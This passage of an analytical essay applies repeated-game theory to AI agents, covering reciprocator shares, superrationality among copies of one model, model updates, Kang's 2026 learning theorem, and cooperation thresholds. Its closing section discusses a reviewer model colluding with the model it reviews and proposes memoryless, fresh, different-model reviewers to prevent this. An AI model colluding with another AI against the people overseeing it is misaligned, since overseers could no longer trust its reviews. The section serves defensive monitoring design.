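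Progress in AI may not bring agents closer to the exact prediction, because more capable agents also take on longer tasks. Suppose a new generation of models makes reciprocators ten times rarer but doubles the length of a task from 20 rounds to 40. In the turn-taking game, the longer task adds 20 rounds of cooperation, and the rarer reciprocators remove about two. Whether agents approach the exact prediction depends on which quantity changes faster, as it did when the two limits gave different results.

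This objection gives reason to doubt that agents will defect, but it does not show that they will cooperate. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that other rare types of player lead to other outcomes, so a critic who rejects the exact model still has to say which type to expect.

### A benchmark with its sensitivity stated

A compromise is to keep the exact model as a benchmark and report how far its prediction moves when the assumptions change. *AI Plays?* proposes a broader theory of rationality that contains Nash equilibrium as a special case. Seven's condition for cooperation is sensitive to the payoffs. Three rounds are enough with the usual payoffs, but it would take nine if the payoff for mutual defection were 2.5 instead of 1. Friedman and Oprea's formula for cooperation in 60-second games serves a similar purpose and has also predicted new data.

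The benchmark also shows experimenters which details matter. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their comparison with constant defection because of an omission that would have looked trivial without the theory.

An analyst using this approach can report so many sensitivities that the forecast rules nothing out, so the approach is useful only if evidence limits the departures worth considering. Such evidence is easier to collect for AI agents, because researchers can test a model thousands of times before it is deployed. AI agents also differ from the players in the theory in ways that change what researchers should test for.

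### Many copies of one model

Developers can copy software at almost no cost and, as Hammond and colleagues point out, can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances. An agent's counterpart will often run on one of a few well-known models. This can make a behavioural type both common and recognizable, and these two effects oppose each other.

If a fifth of the agents in a market run on a model that reciprocates, an agent has a 20% chance of meeting a reciprocator, and cooperation is worth trying even in a ten-round task. But if agents can recognize each other's models, ordinary agents can no longer pass for reciprocators. Suppose that 1% of agents reciprocate, the rest are selfish optimizers, and all of them can identify each other. Two optimizers that meet recognize each other and defect throughout, while an optimizer that meets a reciprocator cooperates until the last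 round. About 2% of pairs contain a reciprocator, so only about 2% of pairs cooperate. If agents couldn't identify each other, the same 1% could sustain cooperation in nearly every pair for most of a long game.

Recognition has this effect only if it is nearly certain. Some of the doubt returns if an agent might be lying about its model or might have received unusual instructions.

Copies also raise a problem for the concept of Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, because two copies with the same instructions may not be able to choose differently. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality in 1983. If my opponent reasons as I do, it will probably choose as I do, so I should compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Let m be the probability that the two choices match. Cooperating then yields 3m points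 on average and defecting yields m + 5(1 − m), so cooperation looks better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

The argument that copies of a model should cooperate because they will choose alike applies in the last round as well as in earlier ones. Many decision theorists reject it, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other does. Backward induction relies on the same reasoning, but we would need experiments to find out whether AI agents follow it. Copies that sample their answers at random, or that serve different companies under different instructions, will also make the same choice less often.

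### Dispositions that training sets and updates change

A behavioural type describes a trained model rather well, though it can seem contrived when applied to a person or a firm. Hammond and colleagues mention experiments in which simple learning agents cooperated more after researchers gave them an aversion to inequality. They also suggest changing training data or methods to make agents less vengeful or less inclined to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss.

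Since unconditional cooperators do not change how selfish agents play, a developer who trained away all retaliation could make cooperation between agents less likely.

An agent's behavior depends on its instructions as well as its training. When Yao and colleagues told agents based on Gemini Pro to maximize their profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the Nash equilibrium. When the prompt asked for the highest total over several rounds, the agents changed their moves slowly, and the result depended on how they started. A company might know which model its counterpart uses but not the model's instructions, which often matter more.

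Model updates limit what an agent can learn from a counterpart's record. Affonso found that cooperation changed greatly between versions, in opposite directions at different developers. In the chain-store model, a store that accommodates once loses its reputation permanently, but an AI agent's developer could replace its underlying model overnight. Suppose an agent has defected in every past task, but there is a 5% chance that an update has since replaced its model, and half of all new versions reciprocate. There is then a 2.5% chance that the agent now reciprocates. If it otherwise always defects, that chance is too low to justify cooperating with it in a ten-round task, but high enough in a hundred-round task.

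Uncertainty about updates also reduces trust in an agent with a good record, but usually too little to matter. If a counterpart is 90% likely to be a reciprocator and there is a 20% chance that an update has turned it into a constant defector, the probability that it is still a reciprocator is 72%. Updates therefore undermine the exact-rationality model most, because it requires that probability to be exactly zero.

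### An end that agents may not know or believe

Yao and colleagues found that agents that were not told the number of rounds seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and that the pattern varied greatly from model to model. Not every kind of uncertainty helps cooperation, because backward induction still works when a game's length is random but has a known maximum. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first described their games this way.

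Agents may also doubt what a prompt tells them. Suppose an agent reads that round 10 is the last but thinks there is a probability u that the same pair will get another ten-round task. Its opponent follows the grim strategy and would remember a defection in the second task. Cooperating in round 10 earns 3 points instead of 5, but if the second task comes, the agent can earn 32 points in it instead of 10. Cooperation is therefore better if 22u is more than 2, which means u must be just over 9%. Agents that work for the same two companies every week would have good reason to think a second task is at least that likely.

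### A theorem about agents that learn

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that certain learning agents approach a Nash equilibrium without special training. The agents play an infinitely repeated game, see every move, and value later rounds somewhat less than earlier ones. Each has a list of strategies its opponent might be following and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then picks one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays a best reply to it. Kang thinks this describes language models, which sample their answers, better than exact maximization does.

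The proof has three main steps:

1. The agents' initial beliefs do not rule out anything that actually happens, so their forecasts become accurate along the path that play takes.
2. The average loss from replying to a randomly picked strategy is at most the probability that two such picks would differ, as a share of the payoff range. If an agent gives 90% to one strategy and 10% to another, the limit is 18%. At 99% and 1% it is about 2%. The loss disappears as evidence rules out the strategies that would call for a different reply.
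3. Agents with accurate forecasts and nearly best replies play almost as they would in some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

With probability 1, play after some round always stays close to such an equilibrium, though not necessarily to the same one. Kang extends the result to agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Each agent's list must be finite and contain the opponent's true strategy, including how the opponent learns. Play must also produce enough evidence to rule out every wrong strategy that matters. The theorem excludes some games in which learning and optimizing conflict, but not the prisoner's dilemma.

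Even if we grant all this, we can conclude little from the theorem about the games in dispute. It gives no limit on how long learning takes, so it implies nothing about play in round 10 or round 100. Because of the folk theorem, reaching an equilibrium of an endless game does not mean that the agents cooperate. Kang's error tolerance also applies to average payoffs, as Radner's did, so an agent that values each round at 99% of the one before could lose the entire payoff range in a single round and still be within a tolerance of 1% of that range.

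The experiments confirm that the standard is easy to meet. Kang had copies of Qwen3.5-27B, a model from February 2026, play a prisoner's dilemma with 200 guaranteed rounds and then a 75% chance of each further one. There were three versions of the agent. The first answered directly, and the second predicted the opponent's next move and replied to it. The third asked the model to guess the opponent's strategy, and then a program simulated possible replies and picked the best, so the program did much of the planning. All three scored 100% in rounds 190–200, with mutual cooperation and mutual defection both counted as success. In a harder test, the prompt described a cooperative plan and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. Pairs of the first two versions never followed the plan in those last rounds, while pairs of the third followed it 99.5% of the time. The third version's score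 fell to 72.7% when the agents also had to learn the payoffs.

Kang proves separately that agents that only predict the other player's next move and reply to it settle at the equilibrium of a single round, which is mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Constant defection can thus come from looking one move ahead, without backward induction. Kang also designed versions of the games with a fixed end, but the main results cover only the open-ended versions. The fixed-end games would be the more revealing test here, provided the program's list of replies included defecting in the last round.

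### Ten rounds and a hundred rounds

Suppose two companies' agents exchange data in each round of a task. Sending good data is cooperation, sending useless data is defection, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The exact prediction is that both send useless data throughout. A reciprocator cooperates until the other agent defects. How many reciprocators it takes to reverse the prediction depends on what the other agents do:

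| | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Points per agent, exact prediction | 10 | 100 |
| Points per agent, steady cooperation | 30 | 300 |
| Share of reciprocators above which it pays to start by cooperating, even if all other agents always defect | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Share that is enough for an equilibrium with cooperation from round 1 | 24% | 2.5% |
| Average loss per round that agents must tolerate for steady cooperation without reciprocators | 0.2 | 0.02 |

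The 5.3% is the earlier threshold of 1/19. The shares in the fourth row come from Fudenberg and Maskin's simpler proof, with rare types on both sides, and smaller shares might also work. A forecaster who thinks that about 1% of agents reciprocate can predict defection in the ten-round task fairly confidently if the rest always defect. Under the same pessimistic assumption, the prediction fails narrowly in the hundred-round task, where starting with cooperation would earn 101.0 points on average and constant defection 100.0. An agent that ignores small gains might do either. The large gains come only if ordinary agents imitate reciprocators.

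These figures assume that reciprocators never slip. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to return cooperation about 7% of the time. Suppose that a reciprocator defects by accident with some fixed probability in each round, and that both agents defect for good after the first slip. The share needed to justify starting with cooperation, if all other agents always defect, then becomes:

| Chance of a slip per round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Very long task |
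|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 0.5% | Close to 0 |
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 7% | 8.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When agents slip often, a longer task hardly helps, because cooperation is unlikely to last into the extra rounds. Agents that forgave an occasional slip could do better. The effect of the task's length, which dominates the exact calculations, therefore depends on how agents handle errors.

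To use these tables, a forecaster would have to measure several things that an average cooperation rate does not reveal:

- The share of reciprocators among likely counterparts, for the versions and instructions actually in use. If a tester finds none, it takes 56 independent counterparts to be 95% confident that the share is below 5.3%, and 595 to be as confident that it is below 0.5%. A thousand runs of one model under one prompt tell us a lot about that model but count as only one counterpart.
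- How each model responds to a defection, to an apparent accident and to a counterpart that resumes cooperation.
- What agents believe about each other. An agent acts on the share of reciprocators it expects, which may be far from the true share.
- Whether agents know when the task ends, believe it, and expect to meet again.
- Whether the agents' goals match the stated payoffs, since a model that values fairness or ignores a loss of 2 points is playing a different game.

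### Which predictions survive small changes

A selfish optimizer defects in a round that it knows is the last. This holds whatever it believes about the other agent's type, and despite any payoff errors too small to make cooperation the better choice in a single round. The same reasoning applies to two agents that meet once and leave no record. Both predictions assume that neither agent treats the other's choice as a copy of its own.

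The prediction that agents will defect in the first round of a long task is much less secure. It can fail if a few agents reciprocate, if agents tolerate small losses, or if they are unsure when the task will end. The same departures can also upset the exact totals and any forecast of the round in which cooperation breaks down. Predicting cooperation is no safer, since cooperation depends on which types the agents suspect each other of being and how they respond to mistakes.

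This matters most where someone wants agents not to cooperate. A company that uses one model to review another's work for a hundred rounds should not count on a known final round to prevent collusion. It would do better to assign a new reviewer to each piece of work, with no memory of earlier pieces and no way to recognize or reward the model under review. Each review would then be a single round, where the prediction of defection is much stronger. The reviewer should preferably run on a different model, because two copies of the same model might cooperate even if they don't expect to meet again.
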